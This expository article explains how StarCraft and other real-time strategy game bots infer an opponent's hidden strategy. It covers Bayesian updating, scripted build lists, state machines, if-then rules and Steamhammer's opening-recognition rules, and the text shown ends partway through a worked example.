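# Inferring an Opponent's Hidden Strategy in Real-Time Strategy Games: Scripted Rules and Bayesian Models

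## What a player can and cannot see

A real-time strategy (RTS) game is a war game in which players gather resources, build structures, train units and fight without taking turns. Each player sees only the ground near their own units. Working out what the opponent is doing elsewhere, from a few glimpses and the game clock, is one of the main skills of the genre, and programmers have tried for decades to write computer players that have it. Some wrote scripts, which are fixed plans or lists of if-then rules. Others built statistical models that start with what opponents usually do and revise that estimate after each sighting using Bayes' rule, a formula for updating probabilities. Most of the research uses StarCraft: Brood War, the 1998 expansion of Blizzard Entertainment's StarCraft. Synnaeve and Bessière (2011), in *A Bayesian Model for Plan Recognition in RTS Games applied to StarCraft*,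 call it as canonical among RTS games as chess is among board games.

### One game from the start

Two players usually start in different places on the map with a few units or buildings, gather nearby resources, spend them on more units and buildings, and fight until one has destroyed everything the other built (Robertson and Watson, *A Review of Real-Time Strategy Game AI*, 2014). The loser often gives up well before that. A typical game lasts about 25 minutes, according to *A Survey of Real-Time Strategy Game AI Research and Competition in StarCraft* (Ontañón, Synnaeve and colleagues).

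Workers collect two resources, minerals and gas. Every building, unit and upgrade requires minerals, and the more advanced ones also require gas, which workers can collect only after the player has built a refinery on a geyser.

Each player picks one of three factions. Terran (human) units are versatile, Protoss units are strong and expensive, and Zerg units are weak and cheap and come in large numbers. The pair of factions in a game is called the match-up, and a plan that wins in one match-up can be nearly harmless in another.

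A build order is the sequence in which a player constructs buildings and trains units. An opening is the strategy for the first minutes, and it usually has a name, such as "fast Dark Templar". In the university lecture *Intro to StarCraft*, Churchill sorts strategies into three groups that work like rock-paper-scissors. An early attack, or rush, beats spending on a second base, which beats spending on defences, which beats the rush.

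### The tech tree

The tech tree is the set of rules that determines which buildings a player needs before constructing others or training a given unit. A Protoss player starts with a nexus, which trains workers (probes) and takes in resources. Everything else in the table below has to come in order. Prices are from StrategyWiki, with minerals first and gas second.

| Building | Price | Needs | What it unlocks |
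|---|---|---|---|
| Pylon | 100 / 0 | nothing | power for nearby buildings, and room for more units |
| Gateway | 150 / 0 | nexus | Zealots (infantry with blades), cybernetics core |
| Cybernetics core | 200 / 0 | gateway | Dragoons (walkers that shoot), citadel, robotics facility |
| Citadel of Adun | 150 / 100 | cybernetics core | faster Zealots, Templar Archives |
| Templar Archives | 150 / 200 | citadel | Dark Templar, High Templar |
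| Robotics facility | 200 / 200 | cybernetics core | Shuttles (transports), support bay, observatory |
| Robotics support bay | 150 / 100 | robotics facility | Reavers (slow, heavy artillery) |
| Observatory | 50 / 100 | robotics facility | Observers (invisible flying scouts) |

The set of buildings a player has constructed by a given moment is their build tree. Most Protoss build trees look alike up to the cybernetics core. After it the tree branches, and players cannot afford every branch at once. A citadel and Templar Archives together cost 300 minerals and 300 gas. A robotics facility costs 250 minerals and 300 gas with an observatory, or 350 and 300 with a support bay. Each of these paths therefore takes 300 gas before it produces any units, at a stage when gas comes in slowly and Dragoons need it too. A player who hurries to Dark Templar will have few Dragoons and, for some minutes,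 no Observers. A second nexus competes for the same minerals. It costs 400, as much as two gateways and a pylon.

Inference is possible only because early resources are scarce. A player cannot build everything at once, so a scout who sees one building can infer something about the others. Late in a long game, players can come close to owning everything, and a single sighting is much less informative.

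### Fog of war and the price of a look

Under the fog of war, a player sees enemy units and buildings only near the player's own units and buildings. According to Blizzard Entertainment's *Manual Starcraft* (1998), ground that the player has never visited is black, and ground that the player once saw but no longer watches is covered by a shroud. Under the shroud, enemy units disappear from view, but enemy buildings remain in their last known state. The map therefore omits a citadel that the opponent started after the player's scout left, and it still shows one that has since been destroyed.

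Each unit reveals only a small part of the map. Observers see further than most units, and Blizzard's page on the *Observer* lists its sight range as nine map squares. On a map of 128 by 128 squares, a common size, that covers about 1.5% of the area. Units on low ground also cannot see up onto high ground.

Players deal with this by scouting, which means sending a unit to look at the opponent's bases. Churchill has the first scout leave just after the first pylon or its equivalent. The scout is a worker because the player has little else to send, and it mines nothing while it travels. On maps with more than two starting positions, it may have to find the enemy base first, and once there it can run into a blocked ramp or die. Better scouts cost more. Including the buildings that only this path requires, a Protoss player's first Observer costs 275 minerals and 375 gas, almost as much gas as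 the opponent's first Dark Templar (425 minerals and 400 gas). A Terran player can buy a ComSat Station, a building whose scanner briefly reveals a patch of the map, but each scan uses stored energy that the player may need later to reveal invisible attackers.

A bot, a program that plays through a programming interface, normally faces the same fog as a human, whereas the built-in opponents of many commercial games bypass it. StarCraft can save a replay, which is a recording of the game's commands. Researchers can use it to rerun the whole game with both sides visible and check what the fog was hiding.

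### Why the clock matters

If a Terran player's scout finds a citadel of Adun, the discovery means little on its own. Protoss players need faster Zealots to hold off the Terran army in the middle of the game, as Liquipedia's *Terran vs. Protoss Timing* explains, so nearly all of them eventually build one.

A citadel seen at four minutes is strong evidence of a player's plan, while one seen at nine minutes fits almost any plan. Each building takes time and money, and the next one in the chain cannot start until the last is complete, which limits how early a citadel can be finished. A player who finishes one close to that limit has gone without something else, probably for a reason. According to Liquipedia's *Terran Counter to DT Expand*, a Protoss player who heads straight for Dark Templar has the first one at about 5:10, a schedule that fits a citadel at four minutes.

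A player can also learn from what is missing at a given time. The warning signs on the same Liquipedia page include a Protoss player with only one gateway, a cybernetics core that is not researching longer range for Dragoons, and a lack of early Dragoon attacks. A shortage of pylons is another sign, since the missing pylon may be outside the base with a hidden gateway beside it. Hiding a building is easy because, as *Proper Pylon Support*, another of Blizzard's strategy pages, points out, a probe only has to start it and can then go back to mining. A player can tell that a building is missing only after looking where it should be.

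### What a wrong guess costs

Dark Templar are permanently invisible to a player without a detector, a unit or building that reveals hidden units. They are most dangerous against Terran, because early Terran detection is scarce. Blizzard's page on the *Dark Templar* lists two early sources, the ComSat Station and the Missile Turret, and the turret requires an Engineering Bay. A Terran player who has no Engineering Bay when the attack arrives will struggle to build turrets in time, and two Dark Templar can destroy a turret quickly. A Protoss player can also show one Dark Templar, wait for the ComSat Station to scan, withdraw, and repeat until the station has no energy left. According to Liquipedia, the warning time is about a minute from the completion of the Templar Archives, and fighting without detection is "nearly impossible". Zerg players have far less trouble with the attack, because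 their Overlords, which they need to build an army, detect invisible units from the start of the game.

The other classic disaster is to expand against an opponent who has put everything into early units, which arrive before the second base has earned back the resources spent on it.

A player cannot make up for missing information by preparing for everything, because all preparations use the same scarce minerals. If a Terran player rings the base with turrets while the opponent secretly expands, the Terran player loses no units or buildings but ends up with a weaker economy than the opponent, and the effects appear some minutes later.

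### Three unknowns

Ontañón and colleagues separate uncertainty about the parts of the map a player cannot see from uncertainty about what the opponent will do next. The first kind can usefully be split into uncertainty about what exists and uncertainty about where it is.

A player can most easily determine what the opponent has now. Buildings mostly stay where they are and last until someone destroys them, so a sighting stays useful. A building also implies its prerequisites in the tech tree, so a scout who sees Templar Archives knows about the citadel without seeing it. Synnaeve and Bessière based their model on buildings because players can see them more easily than units through the fog.

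The opponent's intentions are harder to determine, and no amount of scouting can settle them. A robotics facility can lead to Observers or Reavers, and the opponent may not have decided which until the next building goes up. Liquipedia's *Build order* also notes that some players in high-level games mislead scouting opponents by constructing buildings that do not match their plans.

Information about where units are goes out of date fastest. Ontañón and colleagues roughly estimate that a strategy lasts about three minutes before it changes and a tactical plan about thirty seconds. A player may be quite sure that the opponent has two Dark Templar and means to attack with them, but still not know which base they are walking towards.

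### Bayes' rule on one sighting

Suppose that in the earlier example of the citadel at four minutes, the Protoss player has only two possible openings, either fast Dark Templar or a robotics opening that leads to Observers. The numbers here are invented. Of 100 opponents, 20 choose Dark Templar and 80 choose robotics. These proportions are the prior, the belief before the sighting. A scout who arrives at four minutes sees a citadel in 90% of the Dark Templar games and 5% of the robotics games. These percentages are the likelihoods, the probabilities of the sighting under each hypothesis.

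Now count. Of the 20 Dark Templar players, 18 show the scout a citadel. Of the 80 robotics players, 4 do. The scout has seen a citadel, so this opponent is one of those 22, and 18 of the 22 are going for Dark Templar. The belief after the sighting, the posterior, is 82%. Bayes' rule is the same count written as a formula:

P(opening | sighting) = P(sighting | opening) × P(opening) / P(sighting)

Here that is 0.9 × 0.2 / (0.9 × 0.2 + 0.05 × 0.8) = 0.18 / 0.22, or 82%.

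Now suppose the scout sees the citadel at nine minutes, when it would be visible in 95% of the Dark Templar games and 90% of the others. The probability becomes 0.19 / (0.19 + 0.72), or 21%, so the player has learned almost nothing from the sighting. The result differs from the earlier one only because the likelihoods have changed. In a real game the Dark Templar would have attacked long before then, which is also evidence, but this calculation ignores it.

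The posterior after one sighting serves as the prior for the next, so several weak clues can add up to a strong one. But multiplying the likelihoods this way assumes that the clues are independent given the opening. An early citadel and a shortage of Dragoons are partly the same evidence, because buying the citadel leaves fewer resources for Dragoons. A player who counts both at full weight will be too confident.

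The 90% also depends on both whether the citadel exists at four minutes and whether the scout gets to the right corner of the base. A Bayesian model handles the second question in its observation model. The observation model matters most when the scout sees nothing, because seeing nothing after touring the whole base should lower the player's suspicion far more than seeing nothing from the bottom of the ramp.

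### From one sighting to a program

To do this for a whole game, a program first needs a list of possible strategies, which someone can write by hand or extract from replays. The program can only choose among the strategies on this list. In the example, the two openings shared all the probability, so the program would have mistaken a third plan for one of them.

The program then has to learn when each strategy's buildings usually appear, which it can do from replays of good players' games. During the game it has to update its probabilities both when it sees something new and between sightings, because time passing without an attack is also informative.

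After estimating which opening the opponent is using, a player must choose a response, and the most probable opening is not always the one to prepare for. If there is a 20% chance of Dark Templar, a Terran player may well want a turret, which costs 75 minerals, because going without one could lose the game.

Researchers can test the program by comparing its guesses with the replay, which shows what the opponent really had, or by checking whether it wins more games with the inference switched on than with it off. Even a program that recognises the opening perfectly may not win more games, because it may have no good answer to that opening, or it may follow a build order so safe that knowing the opening would change nothing.

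## Scripted opponents in commercial games

Programmers of commercial RTS games have rarely tried to infer what the human player is hiding. Their computer opponents, which game developers call "the AI" however simple they are, follow plans that a developer wrote in advance. When a decision depends on what the human has built, the program usually looks it up in the game's data, even if the fog of war should hide it.

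According to Avontuur's *Opponent Modelling in Wargus* (2010), the games that defined the genre were Westwood Studios' Dune II and Command & Conquer and Blizzard's Warcraft and StarCraft, which appeared between 1992 and 1998. AAAI's *AIIDE-11 Invited Speakers* (2011), from a research conference on AI in games, lists Bob Fitch as the primary AI programmer for the Warcraft strategy games, StarCraft, Brood War and StarCraft II. In *An Interview with Starcraft's Lead AI Programmer, Bob Fitch* (2019), Fitch told Nekron, a hobbyist who modifies the game's AI, that StarCraft had no AI team. He coded the system, designed the strategies and wrote the scripts himself.

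### Build lists and attack waves

The simplest scripted opponent works through a list. Age of Empires (1997) shipped with Microsoft's *Sample Strategy File* (1997), a guide for players who wanted to write their own opponents. A strategy is a text file in which each line gives a building, unit or technology and a quantity. The computer player takes the lines in order, and a letter at the start of each line determines how it handles losses and shortages.

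| Letter | Item | What the computer player does |
|---|---|---|
| B | building | rebuilds it every time it loses it |
| A | building | rebuilds it a limited number of times |
| U | unit | replaces it every time it dies |
| T | unit | trains it a limited number of times |
| R | technology | researches it if possible, otherwise skips it |
| C | technology | stops and waits until it can research it |

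The sample list opens with a town centre, six villagers, a barracks, two infantrymen and six more villagers. The next line, marked C, is the instruction to advance to the Tool Age, the second of the game's four ages. If the computer player doesn't have enough food to advance, it saves up and does nothing further down the list.

Much of the guide is about keeping the list from stalling. Microsoft advises writers to ask for only one or two of anything at a time, because the computer player pauses on a line until it has the full quantity. Listing an archer straight after the archery range may hold everything up until the range is finished. A list that calls for more than the 50-unit limit slows down when the computer player reaches it. To test a strategy, the writer gives the computer player unlimited resources and watches it build at double speed.

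The list contains no conditions, so the computer player follows the same order whether its opponent rushes or expands. The only exception is that it generally replaces its losses before starting anything new. This is a weakness, because a human who keeps killing villagers early on can probably hold the computer player at the top of its list for a long time.

These scripts usually attack in waves. As Nekron understands StarCraft's system, the computer player gathers the units on the script's attack list at one place and sends them when the list is complete or after 120 seconds of game time (180 in the campaign, the single-player story missions), whichever comes first. Fitch added that the computer player in ordinary games tends to attack close targets, so it keeps attacking the same front. In the campaign, it works out the possible routes and picks a target at random, so the attacks come from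 different directions.

Level designers gave Fitch a map and some rough requests, such as a path to attack along or more use of aircraft, and he wrote a script for each difficulty level. He made the easier levels mostly by making the waves smaller and less frequent. Command & Conquer has a comparable timer, a setting in the game's files called TeamDelays, for the wait between attack teams. Phobos' *AI Scripting and Mapping*, the manual of a fan-made extension to the engine, describes an option that changes this wait according to the number of players.

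A human can learn such a schedule after a few games and then prepare for it without scouting. This is a little harder in StarCraft because the built-in opponent picks at random from a small set of scripts, according to Robertson and Watson, so the human has to infer which one is running. The inference problem is small, with few hypotheses and a prior that anyone can learn by playing.

### Finite state machines

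A finite state machine is a program that is always in exactly one of a few states and switches between them under fixed conditions. Ontañón and colleagues describe it as the most common way to hard-code strategy in commercial RTS games, with states such as "attacking" or "repairing". In a hierarchical version, a state contains a smaller state machine.

StarCraft's computer player divides the map into zones and runs one machine for each. During the interview with Nekron, Fitch searched the source code and found the list of states, along with a comment explaining them. The main ones work like this:

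| State of the zone | What moves it to another state |
|---|---|
| Inactive | the computer player takes the zone → Guard |
| Guard | an enemy attacks → Defend; the enemy takes a neighbouring zone → Staging |
| Defend | the enemy outnumbers the defenders → Lost |
| Lost | troops from a neighbouring zone attack it → Defend |
| Staging | enough troops have gathered and the attack begins → Guard |

Suppose the computer player has a main base and, in the next zone, a second base with six units. Both zones are in Guard. A human arrives with four units, and the second base switches to Defend. Eight more arrive, the six defenders are outnumbered, and the zone becomes Lost. Now the main base, as a neighbour in Guard, switches to Staging with the lost zone as its target. It collects troops until it has enough to win. When they attack, the second base returns to Defend and the main base to Guard. (The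 numbers are invented, and the transitions are Fitch's.)

The machine also has states for harassment. A harassing force gathers in the same way, but once it attacks it never retreats when outnumbered and never calls for more troops.

Each of these transitions happens only after the human has taken a zone, attacked one, or brought more units. No state corresponds to an opponent who is building Templar Archives out of sight, and the machine reacts to Dark Templar only when they strike. It does need one estimate of the enemy, though, to determine how many troops are enough for a zone in Staging. For harassment, Fitch described a function that compares the computer player's attack power with the target's and returns true if the computer player is ahead against either ground or air units. The object that managed attacks, called the Captain, stored the "visible" enemy strength. The word suggests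 that this number left out hidden units, but Fitch did not say what counted as visible.

Ontañón and colleagues object that such machines adapt poorly and that adaptive opponents can easily exploit them. In the example above, a human who notices that a lost zone draws troops from its neighbour can attack one zone to weaken another.

### If-then rules

Age of Empires II (1999) let its developers and players write opponents as rules. A rule has one or more facts, which are conditions, then an arrow, then one or more actions. The game goes through the rules repeatedly and carries out a rule's actions whenever all its facts are true. *Intro To Commands*, a page on the player-written site AI Scripting Reference, explains the syntax. The rule below is shortened from one on the same site's page on *logical operators*.

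```
(defrule
    (players-building-type-count any-enemy castle > 0)
    (unit-type-count-total battering-ram-line < 3)
    (can-train battering-ram-line)
=>
    (train battering-ram-line)
)
```

The rule starts with `defrule`, and the next three lines are facts, which are its conditions. The first fact takes four parameters: whose buildings to count (any enemy), which type (castles), a comparison, and a number. It is true once any enemy has a castle. The second is true while the computer player has fewer than three battering rams, counting those in training. The third is true if the computer player has the building, resources and room to train a ram. The arrow separates the conditions from the only action, which trains one ram.

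When an enemy castle appears in the count, the rule fires up to three times, as resources allow. If the human destroys a ram, the number of rams drops to two and the rule fires again. This is a counter-strategy, and the developer did all the reasoning behind it before the game started, knowing that castles are hard to destroy and that rams are good against buildings.

Other rules adjust parameters called strategic numbers, such as the percentage of soldiers that join attack groups. *Three ways to get the AI to attack*, a post on the Age of Empires forum, includes a rule that keeps the army at home by setting this percentage and the number of attack groups to zero. The rule's only fact is `(true)`, so it fires immediately, and its last action, `(disable-self)`, keeps it from firing again. A later rule can raise the numbers again to let the army attack.

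The scripting language separates what the computer player has seen from what exists. Facts with the prefix `cc-` ignore the fog of war, according to AI Scripting Reference's *Star Wars Galactic Battlegrounds*, a guide to a 2001 game on the same engine. For example, `players-unit-type-count` counts only the units the computer player has seen, while `cc-players-unit-type-count` counts all of them. Age of Empires II players generally frown on using `cc-` facts because human players have no equivalent.

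The non-cheating version can return zero either because the enemy has no castle or because nobody has looked, and the rule above treats the two cases alike. StarCraft II has a similar function. According to a post on SC2Mapster, a forum for people who modify the game, the function counts every unit that a computer player without cheats has seen, even if the unit has since gone out of sight. The writer suspects, but is not sure, that the count may stay the same while the enemy's army doubles or triples. If so, a script that relies on the count would treat an old sighting as current.

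### Reading the whole map

Most commercial opponents avoided both problems by ignoring the fog of war. A rule with a `cc-` fact needs no prior, likelihood or scout, because the program reads the true number. Ontañón and colleagues write that most AI in commercial RTS games can see the complete map at all times. Bots in the StarCraft research competitions cannot do this because the organisers enforce the fog.

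A player cannot fool a program by hiding a gateway if the program counts every building on the map and its scripts use the count. According to the *AI Cheating* page on the wiki for Warzone 2100, an open-source RTS game, a computer player that sees everything also reacts sooner than a human to an opponent's research and choice of units.

A scripted opponent with perfect information about the enemy's army can still respond badly. The opponent that shipped with Star Wars: Galactic Battlegrounds used the cheating count to choose its units. One of its rules trained Grenade Troopers against Royal Crusaders, which they do not beat, according to AI Scripting Reference.

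The guide's writer, who scripts opponents for the same game, still defends a narrower use of the cheat. The computer player places anti-aircraft turrets badly, and without enough defences it can lose everything to an air attack. The writer therefore lets it count enemy aircraft through the fog and prepare its defences before they attack, and does the same for Jedi, which are fast, tough and stealthy. A human gets that extra time by scouting and guessing well, but the computer player needs the cheat because it could not make good use of an ordinary warning.

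Fitch gave a talk called "Evolution of RTS AI" at the AIIDE conference on 12 October 2011, and AAAI's abstract lists cheating and scouting among the possible topics. According to Ontañón and colleagues, he said that the computer players in the Warcraft and StarCraft series sometimes simulated scouting so that the human would believe they were not cheating. A human who kills one of these scouts may feel that a secret is safe, but a program that reads the whole map does not need the scout to return.

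### Difficulty levels that give away resources and sight

StarCraft II lets players choose a computer opponent that cheats. Its weaker opponents are simple and exist mainly to teach beginners, according to *Approximation Models of Combat in StarCraft 2* (2014), and its strongest have openly unfair advantages. At the "Insane" level, each worker brings back 40% more minerals per trip. *TStarBots* (2018), about two programs that play StarCraft II, numbers the levels from 1 to 10. At levels 8 to 10, the opponent cheats, with advantages such as full sight of the map and faster harvesting.

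The training time of one of the two programs, which learned by playing, gives an idea of how much the advantages help. The program needed about 800 million frames of play before it won at least 75% of its games against level 6, about 2 billion for level 9 and about 3.5 billion for level 10. More than one thing changes between those levels, so these figures do not show how much of the extra difficulty comes from sight and how much from income. A cleaner comparison would keep the opponent's scripts and income the same and change only whether it plays with the fog.

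Other games made similar choices. Warzone 2100 doubles oil production for every computer player at its "Insane" level. The Warzone 2100 page calls this uncontroversial because the human picked the level. Green Tea AI, a fan-made StarCraft II opponent, has better tactics than Blizzard's AI and several "personalities", some of which expand often while others attack more. It also cheats by revealing the map to itself and, on higher settings, gathering resources faster than it should. When Microsoft announced a new AI for Age of Empires II: Definitive Edition in 2019, it promoted the AI's ability to compete with humans without cheating, as NDTV's *AMD, Intel, Asus Bring the Energy Back to PCs at Computex 2019* reported.

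### Why developers chose scripts

Researchers mostly want a computer player that wins, while commercial developers want one that puts up a fight and then loses, or in the words of Robertson and Watson, one that is "aiming to lose the game, but in a more humanlike way". Players enjoy finding and punishing mistakes, which they can't do against an opponent that makes none or always plays the same optimal strategy.

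Time and money also favor scripts, since game projects have tight deadlines and a new technique may not work. Scripts are predictable and easy to test, and a developer who wants something specific to happen in a mission can write it in. Fitch built displays that showed what each unit was trying to attack or build and how much time it was spending on each task. Such debugging is harder when a decision depends on thousands of learned probabilities. He told Nekron that he added commands to the scripting language as he needed them, including one for a single mission, and then looked for other places to use them. He had planned to let players write their own opponents and set them against each other, but ran out of time.

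Lecture slides from the University of Michigan warn game programmers that players often miss complex behaviour and often see intelligence where there is none. The slides suggest having computer characters announce what they are doing and giving them deliberate weaknesses, such as a pause before an attack. Inference is especially easy to miss. If a Terran computer player builds a turret because it has worked out that Dark Templar are coming, the turret looks the same to the human as one that the script always builds at five minutes, or one that the computer player builds because it can see the Templar Archives through the fog.

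A drawback of scripts is that a human who finds a weakness in one game can exploit it in the next. Robertson and Watson note that this also makes the game less fun, and that average players easily beat StarCraft's built-in opponent. Some early research systems still could not beat it, including a program Weber and Ontañón built in 2010 that learned plans from StarCraft replays.

Ensemble Studios gave Age of Mythology players the scripting language that its own programmers used. ModDB's *Supporting document for the AI-script programming of Age of Mythology* tells them to start from one of three files: a default opponent, one that rushes, and one that booms, or builds up its economy first. Having three opponents makes the game less monotonous, but each one still follows its plan whatever the human does.

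### Dynamic scripting

In the 2000s, a group of researchers around Pieter Spronck and Marc Ponsen developed dynamic scripting, a method for changing scripts in response to results. They first applied it to fights in role-playing games, then moved it to Wargus, an open-source remake of Warcraft II in which players can write opponents in Lua, a simple programming language.

The programmer first writes a rulebase, a collection of rules from which the computer can put together many different scripts. Each rule has a weight. Before a game, the program draws rules at random, with a probability proportional to their weights, and plays the resulting script to the end. Then it gives the result a fitness score F between 0 and 1 and compares it with a break-even value b. The weight of every rule that it used changes as follows:

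if F ≥ b: new weight = old weight + R × (F − b) / (1 − b)

if F < b: new weight = old weight − P × (b − F) / b

R and P are the largest possible reward and penalty. The weights also have a minimum and a maximum, so no rule disappears for good or takes over completely. To keep the total weight constant, the program spreads the opposite change over the rules it did not use.

In an example with invented numbers, four rules each have a weight of 100, so each has a 25% chance of being drawn. The maximum reward R and maximum penalty P are both 60, and the break-even fitness b is 0.5. The program draws a rule for an early attack and wins with a fitness of 0.75. The reward is 60 × 0.25 / 0.5 = 30, so the rule's weight rises to 130 and the other three drop to 90, which gives the rule a 32.5% chance of being drawn in the next game. If the program draws it again and loses with a fitness of 0.3, the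 penalty is 60 × 0.2 / 0.5 = 24. The rule's weight falls to 106, the others rise to 98, and its chance falls to 26.5%.

An RTS game is too long for one set of rules, so Ponsen and Spronck divided each game in Wargus into stages, each with its own rulebase. A new stage begins when the computer player builds certain important buildings. The fitness function compares the computer player's score, which counts military success and buildings, with its opponent's, and a lost game can never rate above break-even. The update gives the stage result a weight of 70% and the whole-game result 30%, because a player can lose a game through one bad stage and play the others well.

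*Improving Adaptive Game AI with Evolutionary Learning* (2004) reports that dynamic scripting learned to beat scripts that balanced attack, defence and research, usually after dozens of games. Over 100 games, it almost never beat two rush scripts, one using early soldiers and one using knights. This is probably because the method needs some wins to learn from. If every script drawn from the rulebase loses quickly to a rush, the scores hardly differ and give no useful basis for adjusting the weights. Ponsen and Spronck then used an evolutionary search, which breeds new scripts from the most successful ones, to find plans that could beat the rushes, and added tactics from those plans to the rulebase. The results improved, but the rushes still won most of the time. Ontañón and colleagues comment that the evolutionary approach also suffers from the large number of possibilities in the game.

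Dynamic scripting learns which of its own rules have done well against a given opponent, so it can indirectly counter that opponent's habit if the habit lasts long enough. But it updates the rules' weights only after the game, based on the score. If a scout finds a citadel at four minutes, the method has no way to use that information.

### Choosing plans from past cases

Dynamic scripting assumes that the next opponent will play like the last one. David Aha, Matthew Molineaux and Ponsen dropped that assumption in *Learning to Win* (2005). Their program, the Case-Based Tactician, also played Wargus. It used case-based reasoning, which stores past problems with their solutions and reuses the solution to the past problem most similar to the current one. The experimenters drew its opponents at random from a set of scripts, so it could not rely on a single plan.

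The program also divides the game into stages. At each one it chooses a tactic, a short plan that lasts until the next stage, from a collection taken from evolved scripts. A case consists of the stage, a short list of numbers describing the situation, the tactic and a record of how well it went. The numbers include how many more units the program killed than it lost in the preceding stage, and the same for buildings. When a new stage begins, the program looks up the cases for it. If it has not tried some tactic often enough, it tries that one. Otherwise it prefers tactics that did well in similar situations. After the game it updates the records.

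The program did significantly better against random opponents than the best single plan from the evolved set because, unlike dynamic scripting, it can change its plan during a game. If it has just lost many units, it can look for what worked after similar losses.

That resembles inference, since heavy early losses are a symptom of a rush. But the program only matches the current numbers with past ones and copies what worked. It doesn't estimate which opponent it is facing or predict what that opponent will do next, and it can react to losses only after they happen. Ontañón and colleagues place this work among many learning and case-based methods for strategy, and remark that very few of them account for the hidden part of the map.

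Identifying an opponent's script is hard even when nothing is hidden. Avontuur adapted a stock Wargus script for land battles into aggressive, defensive and neutral versions. The scripts played each other on a special map, and Avontuur recorded a snapshot of what each player had done every 70 or 80 game cycles. Avontuur then tested how well five standard classification algorithms could identify the script being played. The best was right 98.2% of the time in cross-validation, where the algorithm trains on nine tenths of the data and is tested on the remaining tenth, with each tenth held out in turn. On a separate test set, the same algorithm scored 67.0% and another scored 67.4%, while always choosing the most common script would have scored 42.2%. The drop probably occurred partly because snapshots taken seconds apart in the same game are nearly identical, and cross-validation can put one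 in the training data and another in the test data. Fog of war did not cause the errors, because the game recorded everything the players built, destroyed and gathered.

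## Hand-written rules for recognising a strategy

Blizzard did not publish StarCraft's source code, so outsiders had no good way to write a bot until the first version of the Brood War Application Programming Interface (BWAPI) appeared in 2009. BWAPI is a free C++ framework that lets a program read the state of the game and give orders to units. According to its project page, it reveals only the visible parts of the game by default, so a program gets no information about units that have gone back into the fog. A bot therefore cannot rely on the shroud as a human does and has to keep its own list of what it saw and when.

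The AIIDE conference held its first StarCraft competition in 2010. Ontañón and colleagues report that MimicBot won the one event played without the fog of war by copying its opponent's build order and taking an economic advantage whenever it could. The full-game event kept the fog on. The AIIDE StarCraft AI Competition's *Tournament Rules* for 2025 still do, and they require bots to turn off BWAPI's perfect-information flag. A bot also loses the game if 320 of its frames take longer than 55 milliseconds each, so it has to infer its opponent's strategy quickly. Hand-written rules suit this limit because they take almost no computing time.

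### What one sighted unit proves

The safest rules come from the tech tree, because a player can't build a unit without its prerequisites. In *inferring enemy tech buildings*, Jay Scott, who writes the bot Steamhammer and a blog about it, gives a procedure for working out which buildings an enemy has from the units it has built. BWAPI has a function that returns everything a player needs to create a given unit. Scott expected that he could simply infer that an enemy with that unit had everything the function returned, but the inference needed more care.

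The procedure starts with the type of unit the bot has just seen. It looks up the requirements and adds a gas refinery if the unit costs gas. It then checks each requirement against a list of every type the bot has directly seen during the game. If a requirement is not on the list, the procedure records it as an unseen building and repeats the process for that building, and so on down to the root of the tree. Suppose a bot that has seen nothing but a nexus and some probes meets an Arbiter, a flying Protoss support unit:

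| Type examined | What it needs | Newly recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Arbiter | stargate, arbiter tribunal, gas | stargate, arbiter tribunal, assimilator (the Protoss refinery) |
| Stargate | cybernetics core | cybernetics core |
| Cybernetics core | gateway | gateway |
| Gateway | nexus | nothing (nexus already seen) |
| Arbiter tribunal | stargate, Templar Archives | Templar Archives |
| Templar Archives | citadel of Adun | citadel of Adun |
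| Citadel of Adun | cybernetics core | nothing (already recorded) |

One sighting has proved seven buildings.

The list of seen types has to include units and buildings that no longer exist. If the bot has destroyed a Terran factory and later meets a Vulture, a fast vehicle that factories produce, it should not infer a second factory, because the old one could have produced the Vulture. The enemy may have built a replacement, but the Vulture doesn't prove it. Scott also puts each faction's starting units on the list from the start. Otherwise the procedure would never end, because in BWAPI's data a nexus requires a probe and a probe requires a nexus.

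Other exceptions follow from how the factions work. A Zerg lair is an upgraded hatchery, so a lair proves that the player has had a spawning pool but not that they have another hatchery. BWAPI also lists a price of one gas for a larva, the creature from which Zerg units hatch, so without a special case the bot would infer that every Zerg opponent had a refinery. Some inferences were still missing when Scott published the code. An invisible Wraith, a Terran aircraft, implies a control tower, and a scanner sweep implies an academy, but the procedure worked only from units and buildings, not from the abilities they used.

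These inferences are nearly certain, but early in the game they add little information. In Scott's typical case, a Dragoon turns back a scout before the scout sees anything else. The bot then infers a gateway, an assimilator and a cybernetics core, which almost every Protoss player has by that point. An Arbiter reveals much more, but it appears long after the player has chosen that branch of the tech tree. The practical benefit is that later rules can check whether the enemy has a cybernetics core, seen or inferred, without listing every unit that would imply one.

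### Timing rules and named plans

To infer what the opponent intends, a programmer has to use timing. A typical rule is that an opponent with no second base by a certain minute is preparing an early attack, because they have most likely spent the 400 minerals for a second nexus on army units. Unlike rules based on the tech tree, this one is only a generalisation about how people play.

A programmer can set some thresholds by counting backwards from the time a unit arrives. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a building takes 50 seconds, its first unit takes another 20, and the walk across the map takes 30. If that unit shows up at 2:50, the opponent began the building no later than 1:10. If players who first build a normal number of workers cannot begin it before 1:40, this opponent has cut workers to attack early.

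Scott's *the opponent model in Steamhammer 1.4* describes a set of such rules in fewer than 150 lines of code. They look at the early game and give the opponent's plan one of these labels:

| Label | What the rules look for |
|---|---|
| Proxy | enemy buildings in Steamhammer's own base |
| Worker rush | an attack with workers |
| Fast rush | basic units earlier than certain standard fast openings allow |
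| Heavy rush | massed basic units, for example from two gateways or two barracks |
| Safe expand | defensive buildings, then a second base |
| Naked expand | a second base without defensive buildings |
| Turtle | defensive buildings and no second base |
| Unknown | none of the above |

The label then changes what the bot builds. For example, UAlbertaBot can play any of the three factions, and Steamhammer at first predicts a heavy rush from it. If UAlbertaBot turns out to be Zerg, the prediction changes to a fast rush, and a Zerg or Terran Steamhammer immediately starts preparing for Zerglings, the cheap Zerg infantry. The Protoss version had no such reaction because Scott had not got it to work. Scott found good reactions much harder to write than recognition rules.

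At first, Scott thought the rules often failed to name a plan but were rarely wrong when they did. After more games, Scott thought they often got plans badly wrong but were still a net benefit. Later counts from 2018, in *AIIDE 2018 what Steamhammer learned*, varied widely by opponent. Against the Terran bot SAIDA, the rules named a factory-first opening, a label Scott had added by then, in 91 of 100 games. Against the Zerg bot ZZZKBot, they returned Unknown in 75 of 100.

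Against several Protoss bots, the rules switched back and forth between Safe expand and Turtle. The only difference between the two is a second nexus, which Steamhammer did not scout well enough to see reliably. Scott made the bot react in much the same way to both, which is sensible, although a player defending a single base has a weaker economy than one who has expanded.

### One game that breaks the rules

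Consider a Terran bot with three rules, all with invented thresholds, against a Protoss opponent:

1. If it has seen fewer than two Dragoons by 4:30, the opponent is building up an economy, so take a second base.
2. If it has seen no second nexus by 5:00, the opponent is preparing an early attack, so put everything into defending the ramp.
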